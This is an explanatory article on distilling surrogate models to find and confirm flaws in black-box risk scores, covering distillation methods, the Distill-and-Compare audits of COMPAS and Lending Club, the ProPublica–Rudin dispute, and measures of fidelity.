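# Using distilled surrogate models to find and confirm flaws in the original model

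## What is a distilled surrogate, and how can it expose a flaw in another model?

A distilled surrogate is a machine-learning model trained to imitate the outputs of another model, the original. Engineers mostly make such copies to save computing power, but auditors want them for studying models they cannot open. Outsiders have only black-box access to many of the models that score loan applicants or flag patients for treatment, which means they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the training data or the weights (the numbers that training adjusts). An auditor can inspect her own surrogate and run as many experiments on it as she likes. If she finds a flaw in it, the original may have the same flaw, and she knows what to test the original for.

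A lender may use a closed model to predict which applicants will default. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes such a case, in which a bank trains a system on twenty years of loans. The data contain nothing about skin colour, but the system learns that people from one postcode often failed to repay. If that postcode correlates with racial origin, rejecting its residents harms people of that origin, even if the criterion looks neutral. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) notes that surnames and occupations can carry the same information (the paper has a disclaimer about the lender Upstart, so it probably comes from an interested party). Deleting race from the inputs does not help much. In *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), Tan, Caruana and colleagues argue that deletion spreads the bias across all the correlated features, where it is harder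 to detect.

A regulator who suspected that postcode was the problem could test its effect on this lender's model directly. But an application form may have dozens of fields, and the fault may lie in a combination of them. With a readable surrogate, the auditor doesn't need to know in advance what to look for, which Tan and colleagues count as a key advantage.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, either in place of the true answers or alongside them. In an audit, the original model is the teacher and the surrogate is the student.

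The auditor begins by choosing inputs, here loan applications. In real applications, postcode and income are correlated, so a surrogate fitted to them may attribute to postcode an effect that the original draws from income. Invented applications can break that correlation. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, generated inputs by picking a random value for each feature separately. The drawback is that some of the invented applicants could not exist, and the original may behave oddly on them in ways that don't matter. Tan and colleagues assume an auditor who cannot query the original and has to use existing records that already include its scores.

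Next she records what the original returns for each input, which may be a score, a full set of probabilities, or only "approved" or "declined". Then she fits the surrogate to those records. For a numerical risk score $S(x)$, she can use ordinary regression, as Tan and colleagues do. They choose the surrogate $\hat S$ that minimizes the average of $(S(x)-\hat S(x))^2$ over the $N$ recorded cases.

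When the original sorts inputs into classes, the standard recipe comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A neural classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit $z_i$, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. Suppose the lender's model sorts applicants into "repays", "pays late" and "defaults", and one applicant gets logits of 6, 3 and 0. At $T=1$ the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%. At $T=3$ they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The ranking is the same, but the two unlikely classes now have enough probability to affect training.

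A soft label is the teacher's full set of probabilities, while a hard label is only its top answer. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability for this picture, yet "carrot" gets a far smaller one. The hard label "BMW" leaves out these relative probabilities, which contain much of the evidence about how the teacher generalises. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that students needed more data to learn from hard labels than from soft ones.

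Soft labels lose all of the teacher's information at both extremes of temperature, as *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) explains. Near zero they become hard labels, and at infinity they make every class equally likely. Even $T=1$ can be too low. Abbasi (2026) found in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* that at $T=1$ the soft labels of a 96%-accurate teacher were almost identical to hard ones, and so added students at $T=4$.

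Training then adjusts the student to reduce a loss with two terms:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(y,\,p_s) \;+\; \alpha\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(p_t^{(T)}\,\|\,p_s^{(T)}\right)$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $p_s$ the student's probabilities and $p_t$ the teacher's. The cross-entropy CE is minus the logarithm of the probability the student gives the true class. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the student's softened probabilities are from the teacher's. It equals $\sum_i p_{t,i}\log(p_{t,i}/p_{s,i})$ and is zero only when they match. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Abbasi used 0.9, and Hinton and colleagues also generally got their best results with most of the weight on the soft labels.

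The factor $T^2$ keeps the balance between the two terms roughly constant when the temperature changes. The slope of the softened term with respect to a student logit is $(p_{s,i}^{(T)}-p_{t,i}^{(T)})/T$. At high temperature the difference in the numerator shrinks to about $(z_i-v_i)/(NT)$, where $v_i$ is the teacher's logit, $N$ is now the number of classes and both sets of logits average zero. The slope therefore falls as $1/T^2$, and multiplying by $T^2$ cancels this. The same algebra shows that distillation at very high temperature amounts to matching logits by squared error. Ba and Caruana (2014), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, trained their students on logits directly.

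Hinton and colleagues tested how much a small network can learn from a larger one's soft labels, using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 test errors, and a smaller one trained only on the true labels made 146. Training the smaller network to match the large one's soft labels as well, at a temperature of 20, reduced its errors to 74. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training inputs. It still got 98.6% of the test 3s right, but only after they corrected its bias against that class, a single number that they tuned on the test set. This is encouraging for an auditor because it means a surrogate can pick up some of the original's behaviour on kinds of input that she never sent, though it is only one small experiment on digits.

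An auditor should probably set $\alpha$ differently from an engineer. Hinton and colleagues keep the true-label term because a small student cannot match the soft labels exactly, and it helps if its errors lean towards the correct answer. That is sensible for a product, but a surrogate that leans towards the correct answer loses some of the original's mistakes, which the auditor is trying to find. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the true labels. In the mimic training that Ba and Caruana describe, the student never sees the original labels, and a perfect mimic would make exactly the same predictions and mistakes as its teacher.

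She can use temperature without the logits. If the original returns full probabilities, she can raise each one to the power $1/T$ and rescale them to add up to 1, which gives the same softened values. Rounding can make these values inaccurate. An interface that returns whole percentages would give 95, 5 and 0 for the applicant above, and no temperature can recover the small probability that was rounded to 0.

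### Surrogates to read and surrogates to search

A transparent surrogate is one that a person can read. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction, and a rule list is an ordered set of if-then statements. Tan and colleagues use an additive model, which builds up the risk score as a sum:

$$\hat S(x) = c_0 + \sum_j c_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} c_{jk}(x_j,x_k)$$

Here $c_0$ is a constant that every case starts from. Each $c_j$ is the contribution of a single feature, and the auditor can plot it as a curve. Each $c_{jk}$ is the contribution of a pair of features acting together. In the lender's case, she would check the postcode plot to see whether some areas add risk.

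*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) observes that surrogates tend to grow more complicated as they follow the original more closely, which makes them harder to read. A surrogate of the whole model may also smooth over regions where the original behaves differently. The paper's alternative is a local surrogate, which imitates the original only near one case. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) had a language model, GPT-6 Astra, write additive surrogates of models that predict the outcome of a stroke. Its surrogates tracked the originals slightly better than an analyst's did, but they had a median of 128 terms against the analyst's 42. A reader can check 42 terms in an afternoon, but may leave about a quarter of 128 terms unread.

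Reading a surrogate's curves rarely works for images and text, because a single pixel or word has no fixed meaning that a curve could show. Instead, the auditor searches a neural surrogate using its gradient, the list of slopes that gives how fast the output changes when each input value changes slightly. Computing a gradient in the usual way requires the model's weights, which she has for the surrogate but not for the original. By following the gradient, she can find a small change to an image that flips the surrogate's answer. She then sends the altered image to the original to see whether its answer flips too. There is some reason to expect that it will. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* that images built to fool a teacher often fool its student more than they fool a comparable network that had no teacher.

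A neural surrogate can also need many queries before it is useful. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports an attempt to copy HateBERT, a text classifier, into a surrogate built on the language model BERT. The copy needed around 500 queries, and its estimate of how unequally HateBERT treated different groups converged only after roughly 500 to 750.

Both approaches are older than the term "distillation". Craven and Shavlik's program, TREPAN, built a decision tree by querying a trained neural network, without access to the network's internals. It considered at least 1,000 instances before choosing each question in the tree and stopped at 15 questions. On four data sets, the trees gave the same answer as the networks in 86% to 96% of test cases. In 2006, Cristian Buciluă, Rich Caruana and Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil used model compression to reduce the computation needed to run an ensemble (a group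 of models that vote). They passed unlabelled data through the ensemble and trained one small network on the resulting scores. According to Ba and Caruana, the small network often matched the ensemble's accuracy with a thousandth of the parameters. Hinton and colleagues credit that work and added the temperature in 2015. Tan and colleagues then used compression to understand a model, as TREPAN had, with a transparent student and a risk score as the teacher.

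### Flaws, spurious features and reliance

A flaw is a pattern in a model's outputs that is wrong, or has no sound basis, by a standard independent of the model. Liu and Yang needed flaws that a program could check, so they planted three kinds in their stroke models: an underestimate of risk for a subgroup of patients, a reversal of a known risk factor's effect, and a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or time since the stroke.

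Many flaws involve a spurious feature, an input property that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sound basis for the decision. Abbasi's example is internet traffic, where a feature may predict the label in the recorded data but fail outside it. Postcode is a harder case because it may keep predicting default well. The objection to using it is legal and moral, and whether that objection succeeds can depend on facts outside the model, which a surrogate cannot establish. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025), on American law, considers a lender whose model relies heavily on zip code, and finds the case against that model clearer if a less discriminatory one would cost about the same.

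What an audit can measure is reliance: how much a model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest stay fixed. For a model $f$, an applicant $x$ and two postcodes $a$ and $b$,

$$R(x) = f(x \text{ with postcode } a) - f(x \text{ with postcode } b)$$

If the same application gets a 19% risk of default with one postcode and 12% with another, the model's reliance on postcode for that applicant is 7 percentage points. An auditor would normally average this difference over many applicants and also check how much it varies, since a model may use postcode only for people with short credit histories.

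A feature's effect in the surrogate may reflect correlation rather than the original model's reliance on that feature. For example, a model that never receives the postcode can still give one neighbourhood worse scores because incomes there are lower. A surrogate that does receive the postcode may then show a strong postcode effect. Tan and colleagues deliberately include race among the surrogate's inputs even where the original may not have used it, and read a flat race curve as a sign that the original neither uses race nor shows racial bias. A curve that is not flat is harder to interpret, because the original may use race or may reach a similar result through other features. Both may deserve a complaint, but only the first is reliance on race.

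### Proposing a flaw and confirming it

The auditor first studies the surrogate to find a possible flaw, then tests for that flaw in the original model. In the lender example, she might notice in the surrogate's curves that one postcode adds seven points of risk, then submit pairs of applications to the original that differ only in postcode. If the original's scores move in the same direction by a similar amount, she has confirmed the flaw, and the evidence no longer depends on the surrogate. If she cannot query the original, the flaw remains unconfirmed. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this limit for the differences they found in their own audits, listing several possible explanations that they could not choose between without further tests.

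For any particular flaw there are four possible outcomes:

| | The original has the flaw | The original does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| **The surrogate has the flaw** | Shared flaw: both models raise the risk score for the postcode | False alarm: the surrogate penalises the postcode, while the original responds only to income |
| **The surrogate does not have it** | Missed flaw: the original penalises the postcode, but the surrogate's curve is flat | Neither: postcode affects neither score |

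Testing the original model shows whether a flaw found in the surrogate is shared or a false alarm. It doesn't catch missed flaws, because an auditor who sees a flat curve has no reason to run the test. Missed flaws can be worse than false alarms, since she may report that a bad model is sound rather than just waste some queries.

Liu and Yang planted one flaw in each of 24 models so that they could count how many were missed, and mixed in 8 clean models. GPT-6 Astra queried each model in three separate runs, producing a surrogate and a list of problems each time. The list included the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on the flawed models. However, of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of these failures were real irregularities that were too small to pass, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something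 that was not found in the model. These rates apply to the whole procedure rather than to surrogates alone, because GPT-6 Astra could query the original model while drawing up its list. An auditor with only the surrogate could not have weeded out false alarms this way before reporting them.

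## What have surrogate audits found in real risk scores?

Tan and colleagues designed Distill-and-Compare (2018) for auditors who cannot query the original model but have records of what later happened to the people it scored. They tried it on four scores. COMPAS predicts whether an American defendant will reoffend. Lending Club, an online lender, grades its loans by risk. The Chicago Police score people on their chance of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. The fourth score is a simple published formula for predicting whether someone stopped by New York police has a weapon.

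### Comparing scores with outcomes

The method needs a data set with each person's score, the true outcome and at least some of the features. Tan and colleagues fit two models to it. The surrogate predicts the score, and the outcome model predicts what happened, such as whether a borrower defaulted, without using the score. Suppose the surrogate adds seven points of risk for a postcode and the outcome model adds two. The lender's score seems to overstate the risk for that postcode by five points. The surrogate alone could not show this, because seven points might have been correct.

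The surrogate and the outcome model have to belong to the same class so that the auditor can subtract one from the other. This is easy with additive models, but there is no obvious way to subtract one decision tree or neural network from another. Tan and colleagues use iGAM, an additive model that sums feature curves and pair terms. The surrogate's sum is the predicted score, and the outcome model's sum is the log-odds of the outcome, $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the predicted probability.

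Each curve comes from an ensemble of shallow decision trees, so it can bend or jump where the data do. For each feature, the auditor then looks at the difference between the surrogate's curve and the outcome model's:

$$d_j(x_j) = c_j^{S}(x_j) - c_j^{O}(x_j)$$

A positive value means that the score assigns more risk to that feature value than the outcomes justify.

Comparing the two curves only makes sense if they are on the same scale. COMPAS and the weapon score already rose linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. The Chicago score was nearly flat below 350 and then rose sharply. Its designers may have stretched part of the scale, or the records may differ from the data they trained on. For Chicago and Lending Club, Tan and colleagues therefore first calibrated the scores by fitting a curve that preserves their order and maps them to the log-odds of the outcomes. They then trained the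 surrogate on the transformed scores. This calibration assumes that the score is right on average at every level, so the audit would miss a lender that overstated everyone's risk and could only find differences between kinds of borrower.

Some of the gap between two fitted curves is noise. To estimate how much, Tan and colleagues refit both models on many random splits of the data. They hold out 15% for testing, divide the rest into training and validation sets several times, and repeat this with different test sets. The variation between refits gives a 95% confidence interval:

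$$\bar d_j \pm 1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(c_j^S)+\mathrm{Var}(c_j^O)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(c_j^S,c_j^O)}$$

The covariance term accounts for noise that the two models share because they use data on the same people. The variance estimate tends to be too high, which reduces false alarms. However, each interval covers only one point on a curve, such as age 50, so an auditor who scans a whole curve for gaps will find some by chance unless she widens the intervals.

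### Two tests with known answers

The weapon score gives 3 points if a suspicious object was the main reason for the stop, 1 if the officer also noticed criminal activity, and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. Tan and colleagues applied the score to 126,457 stops from 2012, with 40 features. The surrogate recovered the coefficients 3, 1 and 1, and assigned zero to every other feature. This was an easy test, since the original was a plain sum and the data contained all its inputs.

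The Chicago test was harder. The police released 16 features and said that their score used eight of them. Tan and colleagues gave the surrogate all 16, and it assigned importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex. The outcome model did assign importance to the unused eight, so they carried information about shootings. This is fairly good evidence that correlation alone need not cause a surrogate to assign importance to unused features. However, the data included all eight real inputs. Neither test covers the case where a real input is missing and a correlated substitute would do more to improve the surrogate's fit.

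Neither test measured how often comparing the two curves raises a false alarm. Tan wrote in *Interpretable Approaches to Detect Bias in Black-Box Models* that work on simulated data to check for spurious differences was still under way. Liu and Yang's clinical audit, which used planted flaws, came closer to such a check.

### COMPAS and Lending Club

COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now equivant), rates defendants from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data, which Tan and colleagues reused.

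They found that the surrogate and the outcome model treated the number of prior offences in almost the same way, which they took as a sign that the surrogate was faithful. The age curves also agreed between 20 and 70 but diverged above 70. At 18 and 19, the surrogate predicted low risk, while the outcome model predicted its highest risk. The surrogate rated black defendants as riskier, and white defendants as less risky, than the outcomes justified. If past discrimination has inflated the recorded outcomes for black defendants, the surrogate overstated their risk by even more. It also overestimated risk for women and underestimated it for men.

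The finding about women is the best supported, because a check of the original model's scores, without a surrogate, agrees with it. Among people whom COMPAS rated high risk, ProPublica found that 47.5% of the women reoffended within two years, against 61.2% of the men. The equivalent check does not support the finding about race, since black defendants reoffended at higher rates than white defendants in every risk category. Both results could be right, because the surrogate's race term compares people with the same age and record, and the raw rates don't adjust for either.

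Tan and colleagues offer several explanations for the differences they found:

- **Too few cases.** Only 3% of the sample was aged 18 to 20, 0.5% was over 70, and 19% was female.
- **Deliberate simplicity.** The designers of COMPAS may have kept the score simple at extreme ages, where outcomes vary a lot.
- **No interactions.** When Tan and colleagues allowed pairs of features to interact, being very young interacted strongly with sex, the degree of the charge and length of stay. A score that cannot combine features this way might have to lower the risk for all teenagers in order to lower it for some.
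- **Hidden inputs.** COMPAS may use information that is not in ProPublica's data.

The Lending Club audit covered loans from 2007 to 2011 that had already ended. The surrogate and the outcome model differed in how they combined home ownership with the year of the loan. In the outcome model, having a mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime crisis, than it did from 2009 on. This effect was much weaker in the surrogate. Tan and colleagues suggest that the company may have been slow to update its score as conditions changed, but this is still a guess. The readable surrogate was useful here because few auditors would have thought to test mortgages by year.

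### The missing-feature test

Tan and colleagues could test the last of the explanations for COMPAS. Suppose the score uses an answer about employment that also helps to predict reoffending, and the auditor's data do not include it. The surrogate will then mispredict the scores of people with unusual answers, and the outcome model will mispredict whether those same people reoffend, so the two models' errors will be positively correlated. If the data contain all the important inputs, there is much less reason to expect this correlation.

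This is what Tan and colleagues found, along with each surrogate's typical error (root mean square) in imitating the score:

| Score | Correlation of the two errors (95% interval) | Additive surrogate's error | Random forest's error | Range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.10 to 0.13 | 2.01 | 2.02 | 1–10 |
| Lending Club | 0.00 to 0.03 | 2.60 | 2.48 | 2–36 |
| Chicago Police | 0.00 to 0.01 | 17.2 | 14.0 | 0–500 |
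| Weapon score | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0–5 |

Only COMPAS shows a clear correlation, though a small one. The data probably lack inputs that COMPAS uses, since the surrogate's fidelity is also poor. The surrogate's error of two points is large on a ten-point scale, and a random forest, a much more flexible model that averages many decision trees, did no better. Training on more defendants would not have helped much either. Adding 3,000 reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and cutting the training data to 1,000 raised it only to 2.1.

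The test only detects hidden inputs that help to predict the outcome. If a lender's score used a hidden input irrelevant to default, the surrogate's errors would grow but the outcome model's would not, so the two models' errors need not correlate. An auditor wants to find this kind of flaw, and the surrogate's poor fidelity might be her only clue to it.

### How a wrong age curve can look like racial bias

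ProPublica had already fitted a kind of surrogate to COMPAS, though it did not call it that. It used logistic regression, a simple additive model of log-odds, to predict whether each of 6,172 defendants got a medium or high score instead of a low one. The inputs were race, sex, age, prior offences, the degree of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. COMPAS could not have used the last input, which was not yet known when it calculated the score, but ProPublica included it to compare people with the same later outcome.

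ProPublica's coefficient for black defendants was 0.477. For a man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, a felony charge and no later arrest, the coefficients give a 17.9% chance of a medium or high score if he is white and 25.9% if he is black. ProPublica's statement that black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score, other things being equal, comes from the ratio of these two probabilities.

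ProPublica's regression put age into three bins: under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that this was a serious mistake. They worked out the effect of age from the lowest scores. According to Northpointe's guide, only age and age at first arrest can reduce the raw score from which COMPAS derives its rating. If the data include people at most ages whose other answers add nothing, the lowest raw score at each age shows what age itself contributes. The guide's formula implies a straight line, but Rudin and colleagues found a bent one:

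$$f_{\text{age}}(a) = \begin{cases} -0.056\,a - 0.181 & a \le 33.27 \\ -0.033\,a - 0.961 & 33.27 < a < 49.82 \\ -0.021\,a - 1.534 & a \ge 49.82 \end{cases}$$

By this formula, a 25-year-old scores 0.87 raw points more than an otherwise identical 45-year-old. ProPublica's regression puts both in its middle age bin and so treats them as the same age. In Broward County, the median age was 27 for black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If black defendants are also younger within the middle bin, they will score higher because of their age, but the regression can only attribute the difference to other variables, such as race. A surrogate of the wrong form can therefore show an effect of race in a model that doesn't use race.

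This mechanism could explain some of ProPublica's 45%, but Rudin and colleagues did not show how much. They subtracted the age curve from the scores and tried to predict the remainder with and without race, using four kinds of model on each of two COMPAS scores. Including race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but only by 2% to 3%. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

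That may be too reassuring. For the general score, the best model's error fell from 0.521 to 0.506 when race was included. If half the defendants are black and race is unrelated to the other inputs, a gap of about 0.25 raw points between the groups would produce an improvement of that size. By the age formula, 0.25 points is equivalent to being four or five years younger, which a defendant might not consider small. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that COMPAS uses race, since it could come from answers about work and education, which Rudin and colleagues expect to be highly correlated with race.

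Missing questionnaire answers are also Rudin and colleagues' main objection to Distill-and-Compare. They think Tan and colleagues probably chose the right form of model, but say the analysis is not valid with so many inputs missing, because the age curve may be compensating for answers that correlate with age. Even after adding county records, Rudin and colleagues had only 4 of the 26 questionnaire items behind the general score, and none about work, education or drug use. Their own method is meant to work despite these gaps, but it depends on assumptions that they admit only the designers of COMPAS could verify.

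In a 2020 rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin and colleagues quote Northpointe's reply that the formula in its guide was informal and that "appropriate variable transformations" were beyond the guide's scope. They read this as a sign that COMPAS does transform age. Northpointe's reply is the closest anyone in the dispute came to confirming a finding about the original model.

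Another way to address the problem of form is to consider many surrogates instead of one. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) considered every model in a flexible class whose error in predicting the COMPAS violence score was at most about 10% higher than their reference model's. For each model, they asked how many times larger the squared error becomes when a feature's values are shuffled between people. A ratio of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature.

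For race and sex together, the ratio ranged from 1.00 to 1.56. For age, prior offences and felony charges together, it ranged from 1.77 to 3.61. So two surrogates can fit the scores about equally well even if one ignores race and sex and the other makes moderate use of them. An auditor who published only one of them could mislead people. The ranges apply to COMPAS only if some model in the class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, directly or through proxies. In simulations, such ranges were reliable when the class was moderately wrong but not when it was badly wrong. They were also two to four times as wide as standard intervals, which seems acceptable when nobody can query the original.

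The outcome model in Distill-and-Compare is open to similar doubts. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) studied the same defendants and found models that predict reoffending without relying on race. Race tended to matter only in models where prior criminal history did not. The outcomes may also be unreliable. *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) reports an important error in the data sets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

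ProPublica's best-known result, which does not depend on a surrogate, is that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Rudin and colleagues reply that a rule based only on age, which predicts arrest for everyone aged 24 or under, also has a higher false positive rate for black defendants, by about 10 percentage points. Neither side can use its regressions to decide whether that excuses COMPAS or counts against using age, because that is a question about fairness.

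### Should auditors explain black boxes at all?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, rejects explaining a closed model with a second one. An explanation that matched the original perfectly would be equal to it, and nobody would need the original, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

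High agreement would not solve the problem, because a surrogate can still use features that the model doesn't use but that correlate with ones it does, as in the postcode example earlier. In Rudin's version, the model uses age and criminal history but not race, yet the explanation from a fairly accurate surrogate is that a person will be arrested "because they are black". Rudin prefers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends", which seems right for the COMPAS race curve.

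Rudin proposes using models that people can read in the first place, and points to a list of three rules that is about as accurate as COMPAS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

This is good advice for a court choosing a risk score, but a journalist, a defendant or an outside researcher usually cannot make that choice. Rudin, Wang and Coker could not make it either when they reconstructed the COMPAS age curve from outside. COMPAS remained in use after this debate. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, for example, examines how well it predicts at a jail in New Mexico.

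The 90% argument is also weaker against an auditor than against someone who explains individual decisions. A judge who tells a defendant why he got a high score needs that particular explanation to be true. An auditor can use a surrogate that is wrong in one case in ten if she uses it only to decide what to test, and then tests the original. Researchers could not test COMPAS itself, so Rudin's objection applies almost fully to those audits. They could still publish their assumptions and press the owner to respond. In their 2020 rejoinder, Rudin and colleagues reported that Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent.

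## How closely does a surrogate copy the original, and what does agreement prove?

Fidelity is how often, or how closely, a surrogate's outputs match the original's on a stated set of inputs. It doesn't measure agreement on other inputs, and a surrogate can match the original on every stated input while using different features. High fidelity can therefore make an audit look more trustworthy than it is.

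### Three measures of fidelity

Top-1 agreement is the share of inputs on which both models give the same top answer. For a lender with a fixed cut-off, this is the share of applicants who get the same decision from both. An auditor can calculate it even if the original returns only "approved" or "declined". However, it ignores differences in the models' predicted probabilities. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, points out that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same hard label.

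The KL divergence used in the training loss also measures fidelity. The auditor averages it over her test inputs, usually at a temperature of 1. The average has no upper limit, so it is mostly useful for comparing one surrogate with another.

For a model that predicts a single risk, she can also use R-squared on the log-odds. If $\ell_i$ is the original's log-odds for applicant $i$, $\hat\ell_i$ is the surrogate's, and $\bar\ell$ is the original's average, then

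$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i(\ell_i-\hat\ell_i)^2}{\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2}$$

A value of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the surrogate does no better than predicting the original's average output for everyone. Burger's "Target-Model Skill" has the same form but uses probabilities and lets the auditor choose the baseline.

These measures can disagree about which errors matter. Suppose the lender declines anyone whose risk of default is above 20%:

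| Original's risk | Surrogate's risk | Same decision? | KL divergence | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 12% | Yes | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| 21% | 19% | No | 0.001 | 0.13 |
| 2% | 0.5% | Yes | 0.013 | 1.40 |

Only the second applicant counts as an error when agreement is measured on decisions, although the original and the surrogate give that applicant almost the same risk. KL divergence is largest for the first applicant, and the log-odds gap is largest for the third. The first applicant's gap is seven percentage points, as large as the postcode effect in the earlier example, so a surrogate could leave out that effect and still make the same decision. If the original returns probabilities, an auditor should use them.

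Agreement can also be high because one answer is common. If the original approves 95% of applicants, a surrogate that approves everyone agrees with it 95% of the time, even though it has learned nothing about which applicants the original rejects.

### Fidelity is different from accuracy

Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's predictions match those of the original model, whereas accuracy compares predictions with the real outcomes. A surrogate that perfectly copies an inaccurate model is equally inaccurate. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted simple surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. He found that some surrogates with high fidelity predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

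Engineers often judge a distilled model by whether it keeps the teacher's test score. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that keeping the score should not be the default evidence of success. Two models with similar scores can get different cases right. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) found that a student language model and its teacher may solve sets of problems that overlap little more than expected by chance.

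Accuracy also makes fidelity hard to interpret, because two accurate models agree on many cases merely by being right. If two unrelated models are each right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent, they agree on $0.95^2+0.05^2$, or about 90.5%, of cases. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three independent models that are 55%, 75% and 95% accurate. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of cases, and the second and third must agree on at least 70%. The second therefore agrees with the third more often than the first does, even though neither is a copy of it.

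As a control, they train another student in the same way from a different teacher and check how often it agrees with the first teacher. If it agrees about as often as the first teacher's own student does, the agreement comes from both models being good at the task. In their image experiments, the controls often matched the first teacher nearly as well as its own students did. An auditor could not train a second version of the lender's model, but she could train a model on the true outcomes alone and see how much closer her surrogate is to the original than that model is.

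### Students often fail to match teachers they could copy exactly

Stanton and colleagues tested whether distillation produces faithful copies when nothing obvious prevents it. In many of their experiments, the student had the same architecture as the teacher, so a student with the teacher's weights would have been a perfect copy. They also trained the student without the true labels.

The researchers first trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits. They used only 200 images so that it would make enough mistakes to test how closely a student copied it, and its accuracy was about 85%. With enough additional images, the student agreed with the teacher on over 99% of test digits. The researchers then moved to harder tasks: classifying small photographs of 100 kinds of object (CIFAR-100), classifying photographs from a much larger collection (ImageNet), and sorting film reviews into positive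 and negative (IMDB).

| Task | Teacher | Agreement on test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | One network | Over 99% |
| CIFAR-100 | One network | Below 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | Average of five networks | 86% at best |
| ImageNet | One network | 85.5% |
| ImageNet | Average of five networks | 88.4% |
| IMDB reviews | One network | 86.5% |
| IMDB reviews | Average of five networks | 90.8% |

The IMDB figures are probably the most worrying for an auditor, even though they look high, because the task has only two possible answers and a student that guessed at random would agree half the time. Averages of several networks were easier to copy than single networks, perhaps because averaging smooths out the probabilities of unlikely classes.

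For the single CIFAR-100 teacher, students that agreed with it more often were less accurate. The less faithful students outperformed the teacher, which they could only do by disagreeing with it. An auditor who picks the most accurate of several surrogates could therefore end up with one that lacks the flaws she is looking for.

Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026), in *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, give a more encouraging result from particle physics. Their models identify which sprays of particles came from a top quark. They trained 30 teacher-student combinations and compared each student with an independently trained control of the same design. Distillation brought the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's in all 30, and cut the KL divergence by more than half on average. Some of that may come from greater accuracy, since the distilled students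 were also better at the task. The smallest student, with about a thousand parameters, was no closer to its teacher than its control was.

Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the test cases by the probability the teacher gave the true class. Where that probability was highest, every student agreed with the teacher, even those trained without distillation. The differences were in the harder cases. For the lender, this suggests reporting fidelity separately for borderline applicants, because the easy ones can raise the overall figure without showing much about how well the surrogate copies the original.

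### Is the problem too little data or poor training?

Stanton and colleagues found that the student's size was not the main reason for low fidelity. Students with the same architecture as their teachers also disagreed with them, and doubling a student's depth improved test agreement by only 2 to 3 percentage points. A different type of network did no better on CIFAR-100.

The student may also differ from the teacher because it was trained on too few of the teacher's answers. Two students can match the teacher on every training image but differ on other images, and more training images should rule out the wrong one. When Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic photographs, test agreement improved but stayed below 80% for the single CIFAR-100 teacher. With the five-network teacher, they tried various ways of altering the images. The best reached 86% agreement, compared with 84.5%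 for ordinary crops and flips at a temperature of 4. Adding random noise or unrelated pictures reduced agreement.

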